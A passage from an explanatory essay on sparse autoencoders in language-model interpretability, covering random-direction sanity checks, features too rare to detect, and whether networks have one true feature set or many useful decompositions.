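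The result shows that we can't infer that a model learned a set of features just because its latents have good descriptions. Heap's team note that it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are not learned features. The same control gives a clear answer where researchers know what the model ought to represent. In a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), summarised by Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while dictionaries from a random network scored 0.01. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the information about the board.

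In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, and each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their latents' descriptions, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

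A direction held to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position can still turn by 37°, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can end up with a cosine of 0.6 with it. This is strong alignment in a space with thousands of dimensions. The SAE's encoder was also free to learn. The result therefore doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov's team also ran the stricter test, in which the directions were kept fixed. Scores for detecting concepts with a single latent hardly fell, perhaps because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. But the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and in one comparison the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Together with the GPT-2 names task, these results suggest that learned directions carry information that the popular scores mostly don't reflect. The team presents its results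 as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Features too rare to find

Even a perfect method might miss most of the features. Chris Olah's argument from San Francisco coffee shops implies at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million or so that Anthropic had found in 2024. In the same update, Olah worried that the missing features are rarer, and that features below some frequency may be practically impossible to find. Claude could identify Olah, for instance, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. There might also be features for single memorised passages, and these could be extremely numerous. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter, and dictionary learning to a telescope that picks out the brightest stars first.

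A feature that is active on one token in a billion appears about eight times in 8 billion tokens, which gives an SAE very little to learn from. Even if the SAE learned the feature, researchers might discard its latent as unused. Templeton and colleagues ruled out latents that did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of failing that test. Most of the latents that failed were probably the result of imperfect training, since the team expected better procedures to reduce their number, but the count of working latents still depends on how much text researchers check.

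Korznikov and colleagues saw the same bias in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. The most common were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four types also failed when all the features were equally common, though the fourth, the top-k SAE, then recovered 99.9%.

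If Olah is right, we can only usefully count a layer's features above some frequency cut-off, such as those active at least once in a million tokens. If the i-th most common feature has an activation probability proportional to 1/i, lowering the cut-off by a factor of ten increases the count by the same factor.

Ignoring the unseen features also isn't safe. Under the same 1/i rule, the features ranked from 13 million to 1.3 billion would together be active as often as those ranked from 130,000 to 13 million. If the probabilities fell as 1/i² instead, they would be active only a hundredth as often, and leaving them out would hardly matter. Nobody has measured which rule is closer to the truth.

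Smith's objection from tacit representation still applies, since a model might compute a coffee shop's location from features for streets, businesses and names without having a feature for the shop. The variance that dictionaries leave unexplained doesn't show whether such features are missing from the model or only from the dictionary. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to this unexplained variance for dictionaries of different sizes in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The curve levels off at about 19% as the dictionaries grow, though this figure is an extrapolation and might shrink with a better method. The remainder could consist of rare features, or of dense structure that isn't made of sparse features.

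### One true list or many useful ones

Olah's telescope analogy implies that features, like stars, exist whether or not anyone can detect them. On this realist view, a network has a true set of features, and splitting, disagreement between seeds and missing latents are faults in the method used to find them. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of many ways to divide the space into categories. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Bricken and colleagues took no side in 2023, although they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features are more than a convenient description. Barez and colleagues still list the question among the field's open problems.

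The two views lead to different expectations:

| | A true feature set exists | Feature sets are chosen for a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionaries | With a good method, splitting stops and new latents go to rarer features | Latents keep splitting and recombining, and no size is the right one |
| Random seeds | Better methods converge on the same directions | Different dictionaries remain about equally good |
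| Interventions | One list gives the most predictable edits across tasks | The best list changes with the task |

SAEs have so far behaved more as the right-hand column predicts. This is weaker evidence against realism than it seems, because SAEs also split features, merge them and disagree with each other on synthetic data, where a true list of features exists by construction. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local minima of the training loss. Those minima come from how SAEs are trained, and would exist whatever the network's features were.

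But if realists blame every failure on the method, nothing could count against the claim that a true feature set exists, and the claim stops being informative. They need to say what would make a method good enough before seeing its results.

The best case for realism comes from networks whose task is well understood. Bricken's team point to an exchange about a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues had found that it seemed not to represent the board with directions. Nanda and colleagues then showed that it did, if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. Both sets of labels describe the board equally well to a person who knows whose turn it is, but "mine" and "the opponent's" fit the network's activations better, whichever labels the researchers prefer.

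Pragmatists have their own claim to defend, that dictionaries are useful, and tests don't always support it. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and that simple supervised methods did better than SAE latents. A dictionary is often the wrong tool for someone who already knows what to look for. It should be more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for, but that is much harder to measure, and the comparison didn't cover it.

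Intervention experiments could decide more than comparisons of dictionary sizes or random seeds. Such an experiment would take several dictionaries for the same layer, edit each in many unrelated tasks, and test whether the same one keeps giving the most predictable results. No experiment described here does this. The closest is Gurnee and colleagues' work on output tokens, which found that only a small fraction of SAE directions lined up with the directions that controlled the model's answers. The rest mostly represented syntax and bookkeeping. A feature list made to explain answers would therefore differ a good deal from one made to reconstruct activations, which mildly favours the pragmatists. A realist could still say that both are parts of one longer list.

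For now, an intermediate position fits the seed experiments best. The stable latents in GPT-2 recur across runs and account for most of what the dictionary contributes, so they don't seem arbitrary, even if some are compounds. For the unstable latents, the subspace is reproducible, but the choice of axes within it looks like a convention until someone shows that later layers depend on one particular set.
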